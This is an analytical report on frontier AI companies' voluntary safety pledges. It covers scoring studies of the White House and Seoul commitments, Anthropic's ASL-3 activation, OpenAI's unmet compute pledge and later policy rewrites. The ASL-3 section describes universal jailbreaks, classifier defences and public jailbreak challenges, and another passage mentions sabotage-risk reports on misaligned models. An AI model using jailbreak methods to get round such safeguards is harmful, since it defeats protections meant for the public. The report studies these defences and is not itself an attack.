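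| What the leader is bound by | First release without the safeguard | Months of public exposure before the safeguard is ready | Leader's position after nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Immediately, by the leader | 9 | Six months ahead |
| A unilateral pause | Month 6, by the rival | 3 | Three months behind |
| A promise with an escape clause | Month 4, by the leader | 5 | Two months ahead |
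| A rule that binds both companies | None | 0 | Level |

The result depends on what the rival is assumed to do in month six. If it would stop voluntarily at the same point, a unilateral pause works as well as the binding rule, with no exposure and the companies level after nine months. If the rival goes ahead, the pause still cuts the exposure from nine months to three, but the leader falls behind.

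Compared with a unilateral pause, the escape clause adds two months of exposure, and for the last three months two unprotected models are available instead of one. In return, the leader finishes two months ahead of its rival instead of three months behind. That is worthwhile only if having the leader in front makes later, more dangerous models much safer, a judgement the company would have to make about itself. The leader could also be wrong that its rival would not stop, in which case it has caused all five months of exposure, and a rival with the same clause could now use it too.

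The length of the lead relative to the pause matters as well. With a ten-month lead, the leader could pause for nine months and still be a month ahead, so it would not need an escape clause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would protect even a short lead by having all frontier developers pause certain work whenever any one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In the example, the rival would stop on the first day, while still six months behind, so the leader could report what it had found without losing its lead. Like the binding rule, this works only if the rival takes part.

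A binding rule also has to be adopted in time. METR's clause would have the leader push for regulation before going ahead, and in the example the leader has about four months to get a law passed. Transformer, arguing for legislation in advance, considered a case in which a new law takes 24 months. If it took that long, the rival in the example would already have had the model for a year and a half.

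## Studies that score companies against their pledges

In 2023, supporters and critics of the pledges were mostly predicting what companies would do. By 2025, several groups of researchers had turned the pledges into lists of criteria and scored each company's record against them. The scores range from 83% for OpenAI on one list to 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere on another, though much of that gap comes from differences between the lists.

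### Compliance with the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage of the text, and gave every company one point or zero on each indicator. Two of the four authors each made all 480 decisions independently, and the whole group discussed the cases where the two disagreed.

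The study used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company could influence its score by choosing what to disclose. For indicators about a particular model, the study assessed the company's flagship.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The published version gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its body, and an earlier version gave 52%.

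Companies did best where disclosure also helps sell a product. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every danger on the White House list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. They did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

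### How a promise becomes a score

One of the indicators for weight security illustrates what such a zero means. In the White House text, companies promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", which looks for employees who might steal or leak the weights. The protection should be comparable to what a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues' criterion was that the company implements insider threat detection for its models or AI services, and they searched for a company document that showed this.

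| Company | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its responsible scaling policy indicates that an insider risk programme exists | 1 |
| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Amazon | No evidence specific to its Nova models | 0 |
| Nvidia | It provides related services to clients but does not clearly say that it uses them internally | 0 |
| Palantir | Not a frontier developer as far as the scorers knew, so credited by default | 1 |

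None of these zeros shows that a company broke its promise. For OpenAI, the scorers cite Rafieyan's 2024 article "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", whose headline suggests that the company was working on something of the kind. Security teams also have good reasons not to describe their methods in public. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies had never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. Anthropic received its point for mentioning a programme in a policy, and nobody outside the company tested whether that programme would catch a thief.

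The 17% is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of poor security. Several of the 11 companies with zeros, including Meta and Stability AI, also publish their flagship models' weights, which leaves little to protect after release. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so they think the others could disclose more without helping thieves. Their argument seems right, and the criticism is fair for companies that ask for the public's trust.

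The average also depends on how companies are scored when a promise hardly applies to them. The abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, but the body of the published version gives 22.9%. Crediting Palantir by default on all three indicators would account for the difference, and would reduce the number of companies with zeros from 11 to 10.

Default points matter more for watermarking, where the average was 92%. Half of the signatories made no models that produce images or sound, and the scorers gave them full marks on all four watermarking indicators. Apple made such models but documented nothing that met the criteria, so it got none of those points. It scored four points out of 30 in total, and would have scored eight, or 27%, with the same record and no image or audio models. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had had at least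 15 months.

A point can also make a company look better than it is, because the scorers credited useful steps even when the company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the scorers note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers were stricter with OpenAI, which had launched a $2 million fund with Microsoft for public education about AI. They gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its nature, limits or impact.

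The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, which isn't surprising given wording as loose as "protecting children". They agreed on about 76%, whereas two people guessing yes or no at random would agree on roughly half. OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator, which means very little. The gap between the top four companies and those below 40% is too wide for scoring disputes alone to explain.

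An earlier, rougher check found a similar pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, flaw reporting by outsiders and public reports. Her evidence also came largely from the companies.

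### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 needed much less interpretation. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, showed the following in December 2025:

| | Framework for severe risks | A different kind of document | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 signatories | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 2: IBM, Samsung | 4: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
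| Four later signatories | 2: Magic, Nvidia | 0 | 2: 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. An update from the same month to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) also puts the total at 12.

The count at the deadline was lower because xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and did not release its final version until August, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out. At most nine of the first 16 signatories therefore had a finished framework in time. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that ran a public tracker of the Seoul signatories, also concluded in February 2025 that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's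 *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It did find strengths in the existing policies, since many addressed biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own or deceive people.

This is a poor result, because a company could keep the promise by publishing a document on its website. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax) had published a framework by the end of 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other leading Chinese developers, had not signed the commitments or published a framework. American companies that kept the promise therefore still faced Chinese rivals without a published framework. The Seoul process worked better within the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all published frameworks.

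### The quality of the frameworks

METR's index includes a framework whether it is strict or nearly empty, and METR warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded the contents of the 12 documents on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance within the company. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

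The criteria come from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Simeon Campos is one of the six authors, and the study in effect measures how far companies had addressed the criticisms he made in 2023.

Anthropic scored highest in the study with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, though the study discloses that SaferAI helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

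Campos's original objection still applied to every company, since none stated how likely a severe harm could be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI came fairly close by putting a size on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it did not say what chance of this it would accept. No framework set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to get around them succeed less than 1% of the time.

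Another criterion asks whether a company will stop developing a model until its safeguards are good enough, which is the core of an if-then commitment. The best score was 50%, shared by four companies:

- **OpenAI** promised to halt development at its highest capability threshold, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- **Anthropic** promised to pause training of more capable models, with weaker language about models it had already deployed.
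- **Meta** promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that added to a danger already available elsewhere might not count.
- **xAI** wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were unjustifiable.

Most of the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues worry that such clauses could lower standards across the whole industry.

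Internal oversight was also limited. Only Anthropic gave details about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

A company that matched the best score any of the 12 achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. This is the study's most useful result because it shows that companies could improve their frameworks by adopting what others have already written, which counters the defence that nobody yet knows how to write a better one. The room for improvement was greatest in governance, where the best scores combined came to 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis the combined figure was only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet.

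The 54% probably overstates what is available. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also favors cases where the scorers happened to be generous, and nobody has shown that provisions written for such different companies would work together in one document. Even so, the median could fall well short of 54% for reasons other than ignorance.

Anthropic's 34% means that its framework contained roughly a third of what SaferAI would want to see, judged by the standards of industries with decades of practice. A low mark does not show that a company broke its word. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. They also acknowledge that they checked only whether a process appears in the text, and could not tell whether it is well designed or the company follows it. A company could therefore earn credit for a capability threshold that it had set far too high. Anthropic's mark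 applies to the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

### A recurring index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes a broader report card, the *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute also surveyed companies about matters that a framework may not cover, such as whistleblower protection and internal use of new models before release.

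The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and again relied on an independent review panel. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI received failing grades overall. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The panel also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and described this as "moving the goalposts". Three of those four companies shared SaferAI's top score for promising to halt development, so the firmest wording in the industry came largely from companies that had already weakened their commitments or soon would. SaferAI had also noticed some weakening, and complained that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible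 correction from a retreat unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them.

The institute campaigns on this subject, and its chair, Max Tegmark, warned alongside the 2026 results that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", so readers may want to discount its overall tone. The claim about pause commitments is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

### Why the scores differ

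Eight companies appear in both the White House study and SaferAI's grading.

| Company | White House study: public evidence of compliance, to the end of 2024 | SaferAI: content of the safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (Google DeepMind for SaferAI) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
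| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The order is similar in both columns, with OpenAI and Anthropic at the top and Nvidia and Cohere at the bottom. The scores are far apart because the criteria differ. On the White House list, a company could earn a point by joining a consortium or describing what its model can do. SaferAI's criteria include things that no company had promised at the White House, such as a stated tolerance for risk. The lower scores in the second column are therefore not evidence of a decline.

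Closer comparisons also depend on what each group counts as evidence. SaferAI's rating, by Stelling and colleagues, puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that they read only the frameworks, and that Meta's describes threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated". The other two ratings also count work such as safety research and reports on particular models, where Google DeepMind does better. Both results can be right, since Meta can have the more explicit framework even if Google DeepMind has a better record in these other areas.

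None of these studies observes most of the conduct that matters. The White House study measures disclosure, and SaferAI measures the quality of written policies. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to measuring practice, but it still depends heavily on public documents and on what companies choose to tell it. All three will therefore underrate companies that do good work without publicizing it and overrate those that write good policies but ignore them. Outside auditors with access to internal records could distinguish between these companies, but the White House and Seoul commitments did not require such audits.

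### What companies would have done anyway

Even perfectly accurate scores would not show that the pledges changed anything, because none of the studies has a comparison group. OpenAI scored 83%, but it might have behaved the same way without the pledges.

The design of the White House study makes this hard to determine. Its automated searches covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so work already under way could earn credit. OpenAI, for instance, got a point for a bug bounty it had announced in April 2023, three months before it made the promise.

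The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the rest averaged 41%. These gaps don't show that signing early or joining the forum led companies to keep their commitments better. The White House first approached companies at or near the frontier, which had more reason to red-team their models and more staff to write about it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Forum membership also earned points directly, because the scorers accepted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies.

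The Seoul count offers somewhat better evidence of an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so Seoul can't have caused those. Seven other original signatories published theirs after promising to, and several of them, such as Amazon and Microsoft, had shown little sign of writing one earlier. A public deadline plausibly prompted at least some of these frameworks. But some of the seven might have followed the three leaders anyway, and six companies made the same promise without publishing a framework, so signing clearly didn't guarantee publication.

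Later scores will be even harder to interpret. By the end of 2025, both the European Union and California had rules that called on large developers to produce frameworks, so a new or better document might be a response to the law. Researchers could best have measured the effect of voluntary promises alone before those rules arrived, using a record of each company's practices on the day it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for future commitments. Each company would report after six months what it had done about each promise, to help show what it had changed.

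## Cases in which a pledge came due

Individual cases can sometimes show whether a promise changed a company's conduct, which the scoring studies could not. They can do this only if the promise required something the company had reason to avoid, such as spending money, delaying a launch or publishing an awkward document. Anthropic's introduction of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 is the best-documented case of this kind and the strongest one in favour of the policies.

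### The trigger for ASL-3

Anthropic's RSP required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, it explained that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below this threshold.

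The doubt grew over two generations of models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards because it was far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to have stronger safeguards ready for its next top model, whether or not that model needed them.

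That model was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one of the tests behind the decision. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet, while another group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, or 70%.

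Opus 4 fell short of that, and all the participants still made critical errors. But the result had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, so the true figure could have been above 70%. Some outside testers also reported that Opus 4's behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2, scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points.

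Anthropic called the activation precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. The step was less optional than this suggests, because by the company's own account, failing to rule out the danger was one of the conditions that made ASL-3 mandatory. The trigger worked as its designers had intended, on evidence well short of proof.

### What Anthropic installed

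AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. It expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little help.

The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each prompt and answer in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact. It rewarded outsiders who reported universal jailbreaks, hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets for them, and set up a procedure for retraining the classifiers when someone found one. Researchers with a legitimate need for blocked information could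 apply for an exemption.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls to protect the model weights. Anyone who needed access to the weights now had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Staff computers could run only approved software. A more experimental control limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights of a large model are large files, so a low enough limit slows theft and gives the security team time to notice it. Copying a terabyte at ten gigabytes a day, for instance, would take 100 days. Anthropic described its first version of this control as preliminary.

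The standard had anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

### How much protection resulted

The RSP required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, a phrase open to many readings. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) took it to mean that the company had to identify the most likely ways in which AI could help someone build such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way. Anthropic acknowledged that stricter readings were possible, including ones that covered less likely routes, but thought their burdens would be out of proportion to their benefits.

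The best evidence in the safeguards report comes from a public challenge to an earlier version of the classifiers, which covered chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four each spent at least 33 hours, and an estimated 50 on average. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

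These are good results by the standards of the time, when universal jailbreaks for most models were easy to find. But Anthropic pointed out that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. In Anthropic's automated tests, the newer system blocked 98.3% of a set of successful past attacks, compared with 93.1% for a previous version, though blocking old attacks is a weaker achievement than withstanding people who are looking for new ones.

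The 2023 version of the RSP set a tougher test. A model passed only if experts who tried for many dozens of hours still got no significant help from it. The version in force in 2025 deliberately set no required hours or pass mark, and left Anthropic to argue that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently. Under both versions, Anthropic judged whether the standard was met. The success of four people after about 50 hours each would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording, although they were attacking an earlier system.

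The report included a testable prediction. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or up to about 73 days a year.

Nine months later, the company's *Risk Report* described a better situation. Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. More than 100 people a month had been trying to find one for rewards of up to $45,000. The company had fixed all the jailbreaks that they and other testers reported except the latest, which it was still working on. Its contractors had also found none for sale, though Anthropic admitted that they might not have had access to the places where people would trade them.

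By then, Anthropic had changed parts of its original plan. It had given less priority to monitoring after the fact because such monitoring had rarely led to useful action, although in 2025 the company had counted it as part of the evidence that it met the standard. Exemptions from the classifiers had also grown. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and there was no fixed cap for a version that served people with US security clearances. Anthropic still did not know how much danger the safeguards were averting, because it had "significant uncertainty" about whether Opus 4 or its successors would really help an attacker through a months-long project.

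### Doubts about security

Critics objected more to the protection of the model weights. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in a revision it called minor. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

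It may not have been. The company did not disclose how many employees had such access, and at an AI laboratory the number could be large. Anthropic also still promised protection against criminal hackers, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic changed the standard just before it applied, which led some AI safety researchers to suspect that the company had been unable to meet the old one. Nobody outside the company has shown this, and there are innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. The outside audits that might settle the matter are not public.

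A related dispute began in November 2025. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argues that a model's weights are no more secure than the computing companies that host them. The RSP promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could keep this promise if the spies worked for one of its own hosts.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky, by then working at Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope because people at a host with this kind of access counted as insiders. Habryka said that nobody he had asked outside the company read "insider" that way, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky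 doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He also said he did not know why the policy defined the term as it did and that he would push for clearer wording.

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, and Karnofsky argued reasonably that it would add little to the danger from small terrorist groups. But a promise is hard to enforce if a senior adviser on the policy and its attentive readers can differ more than tenfold in their estimates of how many people it leaves out.

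### Whether the policy caused the work

Karnofsky has made the strongest claim for the RSP's effect. He began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption, and in January 2025 he joined full-time to work mainly on it. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's models were more resistant to jailbreaks than they would have been without something very much like the RSP. He said researchers had given priority to the classifiers largely because of the pressure the policy created.

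His explanation is mostly about coordination. The classifiers had to run inside the company's products at an acceptable cost. Someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure partners selling access to Claude ran the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. The Responsible Scaling Officer met the teams regularly and followed decisions that might put the goal at risk. Writing the safeguards report also helped, because staff who later wanted to weaken a measure knew they would have to explain the change in the next report.

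Karnofsky helped invent these policies, worked for Anthropic and, as he had disclosed in 2023, is married to its president, so his account is not independent. His concessions make it more credible. He was unsure whether the jailbreak work had been worth the effort. He thought the policy had built up the company's security capacity but might have drawn attention away from routine improvements and towards a few impressive controls. Some staff had believed that ASL-3 required protection even against technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the lower standard that others had in mind, and would have met it even without the limits on outgoing data.

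Documents from before the activation support part of his account. In October 2024, seven months earlier, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards. The plan described controlled exemptions, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, much like those the company later installed. Anthropic was therefore preparing for the threshold before any of its models was near it, as METR had hoped in 2023 that companies would. The classifiers also used extra computing power and sometimes blocked paying customers, so the company had commercial reasons not to build them.

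OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this too. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, with the safeguards its framework required for "high" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. Two companies with written thresholds had now acted on uncertain results. Both may also have been responding to a shared worry about biological weapons that their staff would have had without any policy.

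The RSP also influenced Anthropic's work on a second danger, misaligned models, before the policy strictly required that work. It called for a written case about the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a trial version of such a report with an independent review by METR, an outside check that the ASL-3 judgement lacked. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

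### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. In its clearest promise of resources, the company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

Fortune (2024) reported the following May that OpenAI had never kept this promise, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for specialised chips, even though the team never came close to using the promised 20%. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned. OpenAI had dissolved the team and was moving its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). The company did not immediately respond when Quartz asked for comment.

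One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team could have been far below 20% after ten months and still on schedule. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI did not treat the promise as binding, and closing the team with three years left made the promise very hard to keep under either interpretation. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and only OpenAI has the figures that could settle whether it kept the promise.

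To keep the pledge, OpenAI only had to allocate chips that it already had or had ordered. It needed no new science and no judgement about whether a model was dangerous. But those chips were also what its product and research teams wanted most, and the pledge came without a yearly schedule or public accounting.

### Late documents

Publishing a report on time is much easier than giving up computing power, yet companies missed these promises too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised at the White House to publish one for each significant new model. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, noted in passing that the report took weeks to appear and that the first version, in April, had little detail. Google published a fuller version at the end of April.

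Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

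The letter had a good point about timing, although Google had some leeway because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a number of days for publication. A safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model that people are using, and the public was already using this one. If calling a model "experimental" were enough to postpone its report, a company could postpone the report for any model by using that label.

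xAI missed a date it had set for itself. Its draft framework of February 2025, published in time for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May without a new version or a public explanation. In July xAI released Grok 4, its strongest model at the time, and the final framework followed only in August. A delay of about three months might seem trivial, but it meant that the company launched a new flagship with no finished policy for deciding whether the model was safe to release.

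Anthropic faced a similar complaint in 2026, after it rewrote its RSP. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* (2026) concerns Claude Mythos, a model that the company used internally and gave to a small group of customers before announcing it on 7 April. The new policy appeared to require a published discussion of the risks within 30 days for some internal uses and immediately for a public deployment. Anthropic published its discussion only on the day of the announcement. The article concludes that the company probably broke the rule, and that the case is stronger for the early customers' access than for the internal use. As with Gemini, the answer depends on what counts as a release, and companies often give people access in stages.

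### Changing the promise first

If a company can rewrite its policy, doing so is simpler than breaking it. Anthropic released its first major revision, version 2.0, in October 2024, along with a review of how well it had followed the original, and admitted to four shortfalls.

| What the 2023 policy required | What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest round finished three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
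| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Anthropic used different tasks without first amending the policy, which one reading required | Removed the ambiguity |
| A serious attempt to bring out what a model can do | Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step | Began to track these gaps |
| Tests that trigger well before the real danger | Tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold buffer | Stated in the new policy that its methods could not give confident predictions |

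Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk, which seems fair for a test that finished three days late. The problem with the buffer is more serious, because Karnofsky and others had relied on it in 2023 to guard against tests missing something, and after a year the company had found that it did not know how to build one reliably. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since outsiders could hardly have found out otherwise.

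Another change drew attention only when ASL-3 came into use. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, along with the tests that would warn of it, before training any ASL-3 model. Lovely pointed out that it had released Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The company later added, correctly, that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, which version 2.1 had refined in March 2025. But the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic had removed that promise through its own procedure, with board approval, and disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but did not mention it in its main summary of the revisions.

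The large companies' frameworks also accounted for what competitors might do. By 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had taken the opposite position, that other developers' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

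OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025, two months after restating that framework's limits for the Paris summit. The new version has two capability levels, "high" and "critical". OpenAI can release a model with high capability once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and a model with critical capability also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk in the framework. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

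Google DeepMind's second version, of February 2025, has a looser clause. The company presented its security levels partly as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one developer's precautions achieve little if others do not take them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same, but set no conditions like OpenAI's. A third version, in September 2025, was stricter in other respects, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending safety reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

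These clauses resemble the exception METR suggested in 2023 but are easier to use. OpenAI's conditions come closest to METR's, though the company would decide for itself whether it had met them.

### What a handful of cases can establish

These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic had good reason to publicise its ASL-3 work, while the failures became known because insiders talked to reporters or outsiders noticed that a document was missing. Promises kept quietly or broken in secret don't appear here, so counting the successes and failures would not show how often companies keep their promises.

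However, a single case can refute a sweeping claim. ASL-3 is hard to reconcile with the view that these policies are only publicity, because Anthropic paid for safeguards that inconvenienced its customers. The 20% pledge shows that even when a leading company makes a specific public promise, it may not provide the resources.

The RSP evidently shaped Anthropic's ASL-3 work, because some details of the case would be unexpected without it. Anthropic put strong protections on Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4, released the same day, at the lower level, as the RSP's thresholds implied. A company that was simply being careful about biological weapons might have put moderate protections on all its models. This does not show that the policy made the world safer, because the same engineers might have reduced risk more by doing something else, as Karnofsky suspected in the case of security.

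Two cases are too few to show why ASL-3 succeeded and the 20% pledge failed. Anthropic had an officer in charge and a product launch that depended on the result, and these may have made the difference. But the two companies also differed in their leaders, their staff and what they would have to give up to keep their promises.

None of the cases tested what Anthropic would do if a model were finished but its safeguards were not, and rivals were close behind. The ASL-3 safeguards were difficult, but the company had them ready for the launch. Most people understood the next level to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time Anthropic's leaders expected to have without pausing development or slowing it almost to a halt. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to decide whether to do either.

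## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, subject to an escape clause in a footnote. In the new version, Anthropic promised a shorter list of measures that it expected to manage alone, and turned the rest into recommendations for the whole industry.

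### Version 2.2 and version 3.0 compared

The previous text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had applied since May 2025.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are missing | Use equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to pause |
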